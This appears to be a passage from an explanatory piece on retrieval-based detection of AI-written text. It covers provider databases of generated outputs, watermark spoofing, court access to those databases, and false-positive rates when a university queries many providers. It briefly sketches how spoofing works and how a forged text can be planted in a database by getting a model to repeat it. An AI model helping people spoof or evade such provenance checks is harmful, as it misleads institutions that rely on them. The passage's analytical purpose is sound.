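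The prompt matters for spoofing too. *A Nested Watermark for Large Language Models* (2025) calls retrieval particularly effective against spoofing, and it stops an attacker who has only learned a watermark's pattern, because the forged text isn't in the database. But someone who gets the model to repeat a text adds that text to the database, and only the prompt shows where it came from. According to the 2023 survey, parties to a court case may ask for access to such databases, and Krishna and colleagues point out that a provider could use its own database to prove that its model did not write a particular text.

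Each provider can search only its own records, so a university would have to ask every company whose model a student might have used. If ten companies each had a 1% false positive rate and their errors were independent, a human-written essay would have a 9.6% chance of matching at least one database. A student can also run an open-source model on a private computer, which leaves no record with any provider.
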